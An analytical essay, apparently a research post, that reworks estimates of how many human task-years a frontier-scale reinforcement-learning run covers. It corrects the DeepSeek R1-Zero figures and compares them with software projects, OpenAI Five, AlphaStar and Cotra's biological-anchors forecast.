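Barnett and colleagues apply a similar conversion to pretraining. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on 300 billion tokens, and they say people would need tens of thousands of years to write that much text. At the usual rule of thumb of three-quarters of a word per token, it comes to 225 billion words. The time this represents depends on what the person is doing:

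| Activity | Assumed speed | Continuous years | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 250 words a minute | 1,700 | 7,500 |
| Typing | 40 words a minute | 10,700 | 47,000 |
| Composing | 500 words an hour | 51,000 | 225,000 |

The speeds are round numbers, but small changes to them would not close the gaps. Reading the text takes less than 2,000 continuous years, while composing it at 500 words an hour takes about 30 times as long. Barnett and colleagues' "tens of thousands of years" fits the time needed to type the text in either unit, and the time needed to compose it in continuous years.

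They compare this figure with the six years of maths problems to show how small RL datasets are. But this figure measures the time to write text, while the six years measures the time to solve problems. The model in DeepSeek's R1-Zero run wrote 21 to 43 billion tokens during training, which would take a person 750 to 1,500 years of continuous typing. The RL stage therefore looks about 125 to 250 times larger when measured by writing time than when measured by the time people need to solve the problems.

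Neither reading time nor typing time measures how much a model learns. A page of random digits takes at least as long to type as a page of a physics textbook, but a model can learn almost nothing from the digits. Reading and pretraining both go through existing text, but a person comes away with the main ideas, while pretraining adjusts the model to predict every token, including names, dates and punctuation. A model also learns less from text it can already predict. A tenth copy of a news story takes as long to read as the first, but the model learns little from it.

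Task-time has the same weakness. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a developer used those tasks for GRPO, the model would learn only from the mixed third, because a group of rollouts with identical scores produces no update. But every task would still count toward task-time at its full human length.

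### Tokens per human-minute

To connect human time to compute, a forecaster needs to know how many tokens a model uses for each minute that a person would need. If a problem takes a person five minutes and the model writes 6,000 tokens, the rate is 1,200 tokens per human-minute. Dividing a run's compute by its task-time removes the number of tasks and leaves:

FLOP per human-minute = epochs × group size × tokens per human-minute × active parameters × FLOP per parameter per token

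If tokens per human-minute double and nothing else changes, the same compute budget covers half as many human years.

The worked maths solutions that DeepSeek collected averaged 6,094 tokens. At Barnett and colleagues' figure of five minutes per problem, that is about 1,200 tokens per human-minute. The R1-Zero rollouts, at an estimated 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, give 800 to 1,600. The five-minute figure is still an assumption. At 3 minutes per problem, the worked solutions give about 2,000 tokens per human-minute, and at 12 minutes they give about 500.

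These rates are close to one guess about the speed of human thought. According to a reader's comment on *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, the estimate in the AI 2027 forecast is 10 to 20 tokens per second, or 600 to 1,200 per minute. The agreement is probably a coincidence, since nobody has a good way to count human thoughts in tokens.

For software tasks, a forecaster can work backwards from costs:

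tokens per human-minute = (AI cost / human cost) × human pay per minute / price per token

Kwa and colleagues assume that a human expert earns $143.61 an hour, and report that more than 80% of successful AI runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would. A tenth of that wage is about 24 cents a minute, enough for about 16,000 tokens at $15 per million, the price in Erdil and colleagues' example. At that price, most of the successful runs used fewer than 16,000 tokens for each minute a person would need, and possibly far fewer.

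METR's public run data allow a closer estimate for GPT-5. Assuming the model reads half the tokens and writes the other half, its successful attempts at tasks that take humans one to two hours cost a median of about $1.29. OpenAI's launch prices were $1.25 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, an average of about $5.63, so the median attempt used around 230,000 tokens, or between 1,900 and 3,800 per human-minute. This is higher than the maths estimate, but it includes files and error messages that the model read, whereas the maths estimate counts only what the model wrote.

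The available data give no sign that tokens per human-minute increase with task length. For a single model, if token prices and human pay are fixed, the ratio of AI cost to human cost is proportional to tokens per human-minute. Among successful runs in METR's data, that ratio falls as tasks get longer. Across successive models, the cost of a successful run near each model's 50% horizon stayed at roughly 3% of the human cost while horizons grew from minutes to hours. This comparison is weaker evidence about tokens because prices per token may differ for newer models.

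The fall within each model may also be misleading, because models complete few long tasks and probably succeed on the ones that need the fewest tokens. Cunningham (2026) argues in *Expenditure on Agents* that, broadly, AI agents either can do a task more cheaply than people or can't do it at all. If so, the long tasks that would use the most tokens seldom appear among the successes.

RL compute includes failed rollouts, which may be longer than successful ones if the model keeps trying until it reaches its token limit. In METR's data, including failures noticeably raised the median cost for three OpenAI reasoning models (o1-preview, o1 and o3) but made little difference for most others. A rate based only on successes could therefore be too low for difficult RL tasks, where most rollouts fail.

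## From compute to years: the 10,000-year estimate

Barnett and colleagues needed only four numbers for their June 2025 estimate. They took DeepSeek-R1's RL stage to have used 600,000 maths problems, at five minutes each, and about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. They put a frontier pretraining budget at about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The calculation has three steps:

- 600,000 problems × 5 minutes = 50,000 hours, or about 6 continuous years
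- 6 × 10²³ FLOP / 6 years = 10²³ FLOP per human-year
- 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP / 10²³ FLOP per human-year = 6,000 years

The budget is 1,000 times the compute they attribute to R1, so the calculation amounts to multiplying six years by 1,000. The result is 6,000 years, but they lead with "~10k" and don't explain the difference. Ten thousand is the nearest power of ten, though, and they say only that it is probably the right order of magnitude.

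They acknowledge that group sizes and numbers of epochs could be higher or lower than R1's, especially as tasks become more varied. Later in the article, they write that robust, general-purpose models will need "tens of thousands of years of task experience", but they show no calculation for this larger figure.

### What the exchange rate depends on

The exchange rate follows the earlier formula for FLOP per human-minute, with years in place of minutes:

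FLOP per human-year = epochs × group size × FLOP per parameter per token × active parameters × tokens per human-year

Doubling the number of tasks, with everything else unchanged, doubles both the compute and the task-time, so the rate stays the same. The five factors on the right are therefore enough to calculate the rate without knowing how many tasks there were.

Barnett and colleagues divided one total by another instead of using the five factors, and they took the two totals from separate sources. Their compute figure probably comes from Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1?* (2025), which gives the same 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Their task-time comes from a separate count of problems. An error in the number of tasks therefore no longer cancels, because it changes the task-time but not the compute.

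Epoch AI's assumptions imply far more attempts per problem than DeepSeek's reported settings do. Epoch AI assumed 8,000 steps of 1,024 questions each, or about 8.2 million questions counting repeats. With 600,000 problems, that is nearly 14 epochs. At a group size of 64, the model would have attempted each problem about 870 times. DeepSeek's reported settings, 16 attempts per problem in each epoch and 1.6 epochs, give about 26 attempts.

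Applying R1's rate to a much larger budget also assumes that the model stays the same size and uses the same number of tokens for each minute of human work. Barnett and colleagues don't mention either assumption. The frontier budget is about 180 times the compute DeepSeek used for pretraining, and a developer with that much compute would normally train a bigger model. If the developer divided the increase evenly between a larger model and more text, each would grow about 13-fold. The model would go from R1's 37 billion active parameters to around 500 billion. Each token would then take 13 times as much compute, so the same RL budget would cover a thirteenth as many human years.

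The token assumption is harder to judge. Erdil and colleagues reported in August 2025 that transcripts for the newest RL tasks averaged around 100,000 tokens, versus about 20,000 for SWE-bench Verified. The longer transcripts change the rate only if the newer tasks take people less than five times as long as those in SWE-bench Verified.

### How many tasks DeepSeek used

The 600,000 problems are worked solutions, not RL tasks. DeepSeek collected them between two stages of RL to use in supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce examples token by token, much as it does in pretraining. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* explains that DeepSeek had a model write several answers to each question. One question could therefore supply several examples, and the number of distinct problems may be well below 600,000. Of the examples, 395,285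 are maths and 211,129 are code.

Epoch AI had already described these examples correctly in January 2025. Barnett and colleagues, in effect, divided the compute of one training stage by the task-time of another. DeepSeek had not yet published the number of questions in the RL stage, so they had no direct figure to use. It has since listed them:

| Type of question | Number | Answer the grader checks |
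|---|---|---|
| Maths | 26,000 | A number, expression or equation |
| Programming contests | 17,000 | A program that has to pass hidden tests |
| Bug fixing | 8,000 | Corrected code that has to pass the project's tests |
| Science | 22,000 | A multiple-choice option |
| Logic | 15,000 | An option or a number |

These add up to 88,000. But DeepSeek's summary table gives 17,000 as the total for all code, including bug fixing, which would make the sum 80,000.

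DeepSeek also lists 66,000 "general" questions on tasks such as writing and role-play, but these hardly affect the count. R1-Zero's rule-based graders couldn't score an essay, and DeepSeek used general questions for the final R1 model only in the last 400 steps of RL. If each step still covered 32 questions, those steps could include at most 12,800 general questions.

A bigger problem is that the list of reasoning questions doesn't agree with the reported number of epochs. R1-Zero's 10,400 steps of 32 questions make 332,800 presentations. *DeepSeek-R1* equates this with 1.6 epochs, which implies

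332,800 / 1.6 = 208,000 questions

The 208,000 figure is about two and a half times the number of questions on the list, and adding every general question still leaves the total well short. With 80,000 to 88,000 questions, the run would have lasted about four epochs. R1-Zero may have trained on a larger set than the one DeepSeek describes, perhaps because DeepSeek later removed some questions, or one of the figures may be wrong. DeepSeek doesn't say, so the calculations below use both 80,000 and 208,000.

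The choice affects the task-time but not the compute. At five minutes each, 80,000 questions would take a person 0.76 continuous years, 88,000 would take 0.84, and 208,000 would take 1.98. R1-Zero's task-time was therefore between 0.8 and 2 years, not six.

Five minutes is also an odd average for this mix of questions. A multiple-choice chemistry question may take less, but a contest program or a bug in an unfamiliar codebase usually takes much more. Suppose, for illustration, that the maths, science and logic questions take five minutes each, the contest programs half an hour and the bug fixes an hour. The 88,000 questions would then take 2.5 years instead of 0.84, and code, which is 28% of the questions, would account for three-quarters of the time. The recalculation keeps the five-minute average so that only one thing changes at a time.

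### The estimate with corrected inputs

DeepSeek's published settings imply that R1-Zero's RL training used about 10²² FLOP. Barnett and colleagues used a figure about 60 times as large. This error and the error in the task count shift the estimate in opposite directions.

| Inputs | Task-time (years) | RL compute (FLOP) | FLOP per human-year | Human years in 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
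| June 2025 estimate | 6 | 6 × 10²³ | 10²³ | 6,000 |
| Only tasks corrected, 80,000 | 0.76 | 6 × 10²³ | 7.9 × 10²³ | 760 |
| Only tasks corrected, 208,000 | 1.98 | 6 × 10²³ | 3.0 × 10²³ | 2,000 |
| Only compute corrected | 6 | 10²² | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 360,000 |
| Both corrected, 80,000 tasks | 0.76 | 10²² | 1.3 × 10²² | 46,000 |
| Both corrected, 208,000 tasks | 1.98 | 10²² | 5.1 × 10²¹ | 119,000 |
| Both corrected, compute by hardware, 80,000 tasks | 0.76 | 1.25 × 10²³ | 1.6 × 10²³ | 3,700 |
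| Both corrected, compute by hardware, 208,000 tasks | 1.98 | 1.25 × 10²³ | 6.3 × 10²² | 9,500 |

The original estimate of 6,000 years used a task-time three to eight times too high, which made the estimate too high by the same factor, and a compute figure 60 times too high, which made it 60 times too low. Correcting both errors raises the estimate to between 46,000 and 119,000 years. Allowing for the uncertain length of R1-Zero's rollouts widens the range to about 36,000 to 190,000 years.

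The five-factor formula gives the same answer. With 208,000 tasks, R1-Zero made 1.6 passes through them with 16 attempts each. An average rollout of about 6,300 tokens is 1,270 tokens per human-minute, or 670 million per human-year:

1.6 × 16 × 8 × 37 billion × 670 million ≈ 5 × 10²¹ FLOP per human-year

With 80,000 tasks, the only change is that 1.6 epochs become 4.2.

The last two rows of the table count compute by hardware, using the 1.25 × 10²³ FLOP that R1-Zero's GPU-hours would have produced at the efficiency of V3's pretraining. By this measure, the original compute figure was only about five times too high. By coincidence, this nearly cancels the unrelated error in the task-time, so the original estimate of 6,000 years falls in the middle of the corrected range of 3,700 to 9,500 years.

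The better measure depends on what it means to match a pretraining budget. Barnett and colleagues calculate in FLOP, but their stated goal is RL "compute expenditure" comparable to pretraining budgets, which suggests money. At V3's efficiency and $2 per GPU-hour, 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining would cost about $1 billion. The same number of operations at R1-Zero's efficiency would take 60,000 runs the size of R1-Zero and cost about $12 billion. A developer who wanted to spend equal amounts on the two stages would spend only about $1 billion on RL, so the hardware rows fit the stated goal better.

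Better RL software would raise the hardware estimate, because each GPU-hour would complete more rollouts and so more tasks. In the middle of the ranges Epoch AI now assumes, RL is about half as efficient as pretraining. At that ratio, equal spending would cover 23,000 to 59,000 human years. The low hardware figures therefore reflect one company's early, inefficient RL run, and other developers may well do better.

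All these figures assume a model of R1's size. If the frontier model had 13 times as many active parameters, the estimate of 46,000 to 119,000 years would fall to about 3,400 to 8,800, and the estimate of 3,700 to 9,500 years to about 270 to 700. The exchange rate is more reliable when the model stays the same. To match V3's pretraining with RL on V3, DeepSeek would have needed 250 to 650 years of task-time if it matched operations, or 20 to 52 years if it matched GPU-hours.

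### Windows, Grand Theft Auto and Red Hat Linux

Barnett and colleagues don't give sources for the roughly 10,000 years of work they attribute to each of Windows Server 2008, *Grand Theft Auto V* and Red Hat Linux 7.1. The Red Hat figure probably comes from David Wheeler, a software engineer who estimated what it would cost to write a whole Linux distribution from scratch.

Wheeler (2001), in *More Than a Gigabuck*, arrived at 7,956 person-years. Nobody had recorded the hours that programmers around the world spent on the code, so he counted the lines. He left out blank lines, comments, duplicate files and automatically generated code, and found 30.15 million. He then used COCOMO, a model from 1981 that predicts the effort in a software project from its length:

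person-months = 2.4 × (thousands of lines)^1.05

The formula gives about 27 person-months for a 10,000-line program. Because the exponent is above 1, a large program needs more work per line than a small one. Wheeler applied the formula to each software package separately and added up the results. Treating the whole distribution as a single program would have given about 10,100 person-years.

The formula covers design, coding, testing, management and documentation, but not initial planning. Wheeler multiplied the person-years by an average annual salary of $56,286, and by 2.4 for overheads, to get a cost of just over $1 billion. His person-years are therefore years of ordinary employment. Red Hat Linux 7.1 would take about 1,800 years of continuous work.

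The true effort may have been lower. In work they called preliminary, Fernandez-Ramil, Izquierdo-Cortazar and Mens compared the size of 11 open-source projects with the number of people who contributed code each month. An early version of COCOMO fitted their data poorly, and the results suggested that open-source communities are somewhat more productive than commercial teams. The estimate also depends on which distribution is measured. In *Estimating development costs*, Wheeler (dwheeler, 2006) cited a similar study that put Debian 2.2, another version of Linux, at more than 14,000 person-years.

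The available figures for *Grand Theft Auto V* are staff numbers. In MCV's *Over 1000 people made GTA V*, the president of Rockstar North confirms a team of more than 1,000 and says the real number is "probably more, much more". Fortune's *Grand Theft Auto V targets $1.5 billion video game bounty* (2013) gives the development time as five years. A thousand people working full-time for five years would put in 5,000 working years. Many of them probably worked on only part of the project, which would lower the total, but a larger team would raise it. Reaching 10,000 working years would have taken an average of 2,000 full-time staff over the five years.

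Microsoft doesn't seem to have published a total for Windows Server 2008, but it says more than 5,000 developers and more than 2,500 testers worked on the previous version, Windows Server 2003, over three years. If 7,500 people had worked for the full three years, that would be 22,500 working years. The HFT Guy's *What takes longer to build, Windows or the Great Pyramid?* quotes smaller numbers from a book about building Windows. Its 2,000 developers and 2,400 testers would have put in 13,200 working years over the same period.

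That blog post also shows how much a COCOMO estimate depends on its constants. The book puts Windows Server 2003 at 50 million lines of code. Wheeler's version of the formula gives about 17,000 person-years for that many lines. The HFT Guy uses constants meant for very difficult projects, with an exponent of 1.2 instead of 1.05, and gets about 100,000 person-years.

We can also roughly check the estimate against spending. Microsoft developed Windows Server 2008 alongside Windows Vista, its version for home and office computers. An article in Communications of the ACM, written before Vista went on sale, projected that programming and testing would cost more than $2 billion in total. At $200,000 per employee per year, $2 billion pays for 10,000 years of work.

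| Project | Basis | Working years | Continuous years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Grand Theft Auto V* | 1,000 people for five years | 5,000 | 1,100 |
| Red Hat Linux 7.1 | Lines of code, COCOMO | 8,000 | 1,800 |
| Windows Server 2003, book's figures | 4,400 people for three years | 13,200 | 3,000 |
| Windows Server 2003, Microsoft's figures | 7,500 people for three years | 22,500 | 5,100 |
| RL estimate as published | Compute | 44,000 | 10,000 |

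10,000 years is a fair order of magnitude for all three projects, but only in working years. Converted to working years, the RL estimate is two to nine times as large as the totals for the projects in the table. The corrected estimates for a model of R1's size, 3,700 to 119,000 continuous years, equal about 16,000 to 520,000 working years, or 2 to 65 times the total for Red Hat.

### Tasks long enough to fill the years

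A software project is very different from a set of five-minute problems, even when both are measured in the same units. Ten thousand continuous years, divided into five-minute tasks, is about a billion tasks. At $200 each, the low end of the prices that Barber and Denain heard, they would cost $200 billion, far more than the computation. Simple maths problems can be much cheaper, but an RL run on this scale would still need tasks that are either far longer or far cheaper to make.

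Barnett and colleagues propose getting the tasks from existing software, a method they call replication training. The model receives a detailed specification and has to write a program that behaves exactly like an existing one. The grader runs both programs and checks whether they behave identically. The researchers suggest starting with command-line tools for obscure encryption methods and moving on to websites, professional software and games. People have already written a great deal of software for other reasons, so it would provide training material for RL, as web pages did for pretraining. If each program took a person a month of ordinary work, about 167 hours, 10,000 continuous years would require around 525,000 programs rather than a billion problems. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that writing tests thorough enough to catch every difference in behaviour still takes a lot of engineering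 work. They also note that programmers rarely need to copy a program exactly, outside of jobs such as moving old software to a new system. They doubt that replication training would be enough to automate all work, because a model could become very good at building software from a precise specification and still be poor at managing a project or deciding what to build.

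## Two older conversions: simulated game years and horizon length

Researchers have also measured the training of game-playing AI systems in years of play. OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 by playing against itself, had played about 45,000 years of Dota by the time it beat the world champions in April 2019, according to OpenAI (2019). That is more than four times the 10,000 years that Barnett and colleagues estimate for a frontier RL run, although the two totals count years differently and OpenAI Five used about a ten-thousandth of the compute.

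### Years of simulated play

A game of Dota 2 pits two teams of five against each other and lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI ran many games in parallel and added up the in-game time. The total averaged 250 years of play per day over 180 days of training.

Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put the training compute at 770 petaflop/s-days, give or take 50. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the exchange rate is:

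- 770 × 8.64 × 10¹⁹ ≈ 6.7 × 10²² FLOP
- 6.7 × 10²² FLOP / 45,000 years ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per simulated year

This compute figure covers only the updates to the model. Choosing the moves took another forward pass, which would add about a third, since a forward pass usually takes 2 operations for every 6 in an update. The updates made up only about 30% of the cost in dollars, because OpenAI also paid for the chips used to choose the moves and for tens of thousands of processors to run the game.

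OpenAI kept changing the game rules and the model during those ten months, so it later trained a second model, called Rerun, from scratch on the final version. Rerun used 150 petaflop/s-days and won over 98% of its games against the original. Its published settings imply about 7,400 years of play (56,000 versions of the model × 32 updates × 983,040 moves × 0.133 seconds). The compute per simulated year is almost the same as before, at 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. But Rerun became the better player with only a sixth of the years, so total simulated years are a poor guide to skill, even within one game.

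AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft II, played far more. Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) lists it at 400,000 years of play and roughly 10²³ FLOP. She lists OpenAI Five at only 7,000 years, which fits Rerun much better than the original system. In robotics, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) reports about 13,000 years of simulated practice.

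All these totals include every attempt, unlike task-time. For example, at five minutes per attempt, the 5.3 million rollouts in DeepSeek's R1-Zero run come to 51 years, compared with a task-time of 0.8 to 2 years.

| Run | Years | Training compute (FLOP) | FLOP per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | 45,000 | 6.7 × 10²² | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| Rerun | 7,400 | 1.3 × 10²² | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| AlphaStar | 400,000 | about 10²³ | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ |
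| R1-Zero, every attempt | 51 | 10²² | 2 × 10²⁰ |
| R1-Zero, each task once | 0.8 to 2 | 10²² | 0.5 to 1.3 × 10²² |

At R1-Zero's rate per attempt, the frontier budget of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP would cover about 3 million years, compared with 46,000 to 119,000 years of task-time. The 10,000-year estimate and OpenAI Five's 45,000 years are therefore not directly comparable, because the difference in counting rules alone changes the result by a factor of 26 to 67.

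Even when both totals include every attempt, a year of R1-Zero's experience took about 130 times as much compute as a year of Dota. Most of the difference comes from model size. R1-Zero used 37 billion parameters for each token, while OpenAI Five used about 0.8 billion for each move, in five copies of a 159-million-parameter network. R1-Zero also wrote about 21 tokens for each second a person would need, while OpenAI Five made 7.5 moves per second.

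It isn't clear what OpenAI Five's task-time would be. If Dota is one task, it is 45 minutes. But OpenAI Five could play 17 characters, which allows 4,900,896 match-ups between two teams of five. If each match-up is a separate task, the task-time is about 420 years, and OpenAI Five played each one about 100 times on average. Either way, OpenAI didn't have to write new tasks to give OpenAI Five more practice, because its opponent improved along with it.

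Researchers also disagree about whose time to count. OpenAI Five was playing 180 years of Dota a day in 2018. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) multiplied that by the five players on a team and got 900 years a day.

People learn far more than models do from each hour of play. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, studied a one-against-one version of Dota and extrapolated their results to an infinitely large model. They crudely estimate that a person using 100 to 1,000 times less experience could reach in 50 to 500 hours the level this model would reach after 5 billion moves. They expect a smaller gap for pretrained models, since their own models started from nothing, whereas people can already plan and recognise threats when they start playing.

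### From task length to compute

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, works in the opposite direction. It starts with how much experience a model needs before it gets useful feedback, and calculates the compute needed to train it. Cotra wanted to forecast when developers could afford to train "transformative" AI, which she describes as able to speed up economic growth about tenfold. People usually call the report "biological anchors" or "bio anchors" because it uses the human brain and other biological systems as reference points. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* said it had probably influenced many AI safety researchers, although few were likely to have read all 200-odd pages.

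The main formula is:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the compute the model uses per subjective second, meaning a second of thought at human speed.
- H is the effective horizon length, in subjective seconds per sample.
- K × P^α is the number of samples. P is the number of parameters, and K and α describe how the need for data grows with the size of the model.

The effective horizon length is the amount of experience a model must process, on average, before it is possible to tell with a given level of confidence whether a small change made the model better or worse. It can be very short for text prediction, because the model gets feedback on every token. If a model runs a simulated company and gets a score only at the end of the year, the horizon could be a year or more. Noisy or rare rewards also lengthen the horizon, so it can differ from the length of the task. It also differs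 from METR's time horizon, which measures the tasks a finished model can do.

Cotra's central estimate for F is 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, ten times her central estimate for the brain. She puts P at around 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain. In a worked example about learning video games, she uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8. With these values, the number of samples is

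1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁴

or about two per parameter. If each sample takes 32 subjective seconds, the total is

10¹⁶ × 32 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10³² FLOP

Cotra considers every horizon from one second to several years plausible, and calls this her biggest source of uncertainty. She divides the range into three cases:

| Case | Range of H | Middle value | FLOP from the central values | Cotra's median FLOP | Years of experience in her median |
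|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 2 × 10³² | 10³¹ | 32 million |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | 2 × 10³⁵ | 3 × 10³⁴ | 95 billion |
| Long | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 1 year | 2 × 10³⁸ | 10³⁸ | 320 trillion |

Her medians are lower than the simple products because she combined whole probability distributions instead of single values. (Her report gives the lower end of the long range as 8.8 hours, but it would have to be 1.7 weeks for the middle value to be one year.) The last column is her median divided by 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. Like the totals for games, it includes every sample.

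Even the short-horizon case needs about 17,000 times the frontier budget of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, mainly because Cotra assumes such a large model. Longer horizons raise the requirement by up to seven more orders of magnitude.

She took the long case seriously because she thought that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, and that evolution had produced this ability by selecting among animals over whole lifetimes. Training a model to learn efficiently might likewise require letting it learn for months or years before scoring it.

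Cotra also lists ways to shorten the horizon. People can reward each step that looks sensible instead of waiting for the final outcome, or developers can train a model on short reasoning steps and chain them together. A model might also learn mostly from short samples and need only a few long ones. To illustrate, she supposes that a fixed share of the data goes to one-second skills, the same share of the remainder to ten-second skills, and so on up to about 32 years. Nobody knew whether the share was closer to 80%, which would make the average horizon 15 minutes, or to 20%, which would make it 4.4 years.

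### Testing the effect of the horizon

Cotra's formula assumes that doubling the horizon doubles the compute. Hilton and colleagues tested this with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. At each step, the model receives an image of a digit, predicts which digit it shows, and immediately gets a reward of 1 or 0. The next digit is random, so the model's prediction doesn't affect later rewards.

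The researchers then deliberately made the feedback less precise. In one version, the training program credited each reward only to the guess that had earned it. In the others, it also credited earlier guesses, with weights that fell off more slowly as the horizon h increased. At the longest setting, 256 steps, a correct guess gave a little credit to hundreds of earlier, unrelated guesses. The task stayed the same, so any extra training was due to the difficulty of working out which guesses had earned the rewards.

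Their theory predicts that the noise in each update has a fixed part, which comes from the task, and a part proportional to about h. More samples average out the noise, so the number needed should follow a straight line:

samples needed = a + b × h

They trained models of several sizes and counted the guesses each needed to reach 99% accuracy. The results followed the line closely, though less so for large models and short horizons. At the shortest horizons, the number of guesses needed fell as the horizon grew. They suspect poorly chosen training settings caused this.

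Because of the constant a, lengthening the horizon raises the number of samples less than Cotra assumed. Suppose a is 1,000 and b is 1. Increasing the horizon from 1 step to 100 then raises the number of samples from 1,001 to 1,100, or by 10%, while Cotra's formula would multiply it by 100. The number of samples becomes roughly proportional to the horizon h only when h is much larger than 1,000. Hilton and colleagues say it is unclear whether any realistic tasks reach that point.

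Real long tasks are also harder in ways this experiment leaves out. A model that has to run a company must find a sequence of good decisions before it can earn any reward, and its early mistakes affect everything that follows. In the digit task, the model could get one guess in ten right by chance and never had to explore. The experiment therefore isolates one difficulty of long horizons and does not measure the effect of rare rewards, which could matter more. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) cites the result to support adjusting the number of steps that language-model agents take during training, but those agents face the difficulties that the digit task lacks.

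The same researchers found that a model of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota as on the digit task with a horizon of one. A longer horizon might explain part of this difference, but the tasks also differ in many other ways. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) used small runs on two games to predict the results of runs with up to 100 times as much compute. Developers may therefore be able to measure how much training a particular task needs instead of calculating it from an assumed horizon.

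Dota is a more realistic but less controlled test of long horizons. OpenAI Five used an existing method on a very large scale, although RL researchers, including OpenAI's own, had generally expected long horizons to require fundamentally new methods (OpenAI, 2018). Berner and colleagues took a skilled version trained with a three-minute horizon and continued training it with horizons of up to 12 minutes. It won more games, with diminishing returns at the longest settings. A developer can evidently teach most of a skill with a short horizon and lengthen the horizon later, which takes much less compute than using the long horizon throughout.

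### Long tasks without long episodes

Language models learned to do long tasks in a way Cotra had considered possible but uncertain. They start with pretraining, which gives feedback on every token. The training text contains many products of long work, such as finished programs and proofs, and a model can learn from these without spending months on each one.

DeepSeek's training averaged only about 1.002 tokens per piece of feedback. V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text, each with its own feedback, and R1-Zero was then trained on 5.3 million rollouts of roughly 6,000 tokens, each with one score. Even if RL had used as many tokens as pretraining, in rollouts of 100,000 tokens, the average would be only about 2. This calculation wrongly treats every piece of feedback as equally useful, but it shows why occasional long episodes need not greatly increase the compute for the whole training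 run.

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) named the possibility of short-horizon training as one of her main reasons for expecting transformative AI sooner. Her other reasons included surprisingly fast progress and a lower bar for what counts as transformative. She put the chance of transformative AI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, and moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040. She later gave a median of 2031 or 2032, but for a less demanding milestone.

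Besides the horizon, the assumed growth in compute also made the 2020 forecast too slow. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* reports an analysis that found Cotra had underestimated the annual growth of effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with improvements in algorithms. Faster growth would have brought her dates forward even if she had been right about horizons.

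Progress on long tasks is more direct evidence. On the measure that Kwa and colleagues introduced, the time horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to around 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. Suppose that doing hour-long tasks required hour-long samples throughout training. For a model with V3's 37 billion active parameters, Cotra's values of K and α give 4.8 × 10¹¹ samples. At 1,200 tokens per human-minute, an hour is 72,000 tokens, so the total would be

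4.8 × 10¹¹ × 72,000 × 2 × 37 billion ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP

This is nearly 800 times V3's pretraining compute and more than four times the frontier budget that Barnett and colleagues assumed. Yet the best models could already do about half of METR's hour-long tasks in early 2025, which makes it very unlikely that the effective horizon has to be as long as the tasks. The test is inexact because the models' developers don't publish their sizes.

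One explanation is that many long tasks are chains of short steps. Ududec (2025) models METR's results this way in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*. In the simplest version, where a single mistake ruins the task, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing 693. If better training on short steps raised accuracy that much, the model could do tasks ten times as long. Ududec's model doesn't explain some patterns in the data, and real agents can often notice and fix their mistakes.

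How easily a task can be checked also seems to matter. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that time horizons are around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to verify than on METR's tasks. Its author had expected them to be only about four times longer. Clear tests let a model check its work as it goes and let developers train it with RL on many similar tasks, so either or both could explain the gap. The result suggests that a task's length is a poor guide to how much training it needs.

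These results don't rule out Cotra's long-horizon case for the ability that worried her most, learning an unfamiliar job over several months. METR's tasks take people hours or days, and a model can do many of them with knowledge it already has.

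## What developers spend on reinforcement learning and pretraining

Barnett and colleagues asked how many years' worth of human tasks RL would cover if its budget matched pretraining's. xAI, which makes the Grok models, and Cursor, which makes a coding tool, have since said that their RL budgets reached that level. The largest developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, don't publish the pretraining or RL compute of their current flagship models, so the evidence about them comes from charts, executives' remarks and outside estimates.

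### Small budgets in early 2025

At the start of 2025, RL accounted for a tiny share of training compute in the few models that outsiders could check. DeepSeek's RL run for R1-Zero used about 0.3% as many FLOP as pretraining. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* gives estimates for two other models.

Nvidia reported that the RL stage of Llama-Nemotron Ultra took 140,000 hours on its H100 chips. Epoch AI assumed 30% utilisation, which gives about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. That is 0.4% of the 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Meta had used to pretrain the original model, Llama 3.1 405B. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning with RL for only 90 steps, with 64 problems per step and 8 rollouts per problem. Epoch AI took an average length of about 10,000 tokens from a chart and multiplied by 6 operations per parameter:

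90 × 64 × 8 × 10,000 × 14 billion × 6 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

The result is less than 0.01% of pretraining, and using 8 operations instead of 6 would raise it by only a third.

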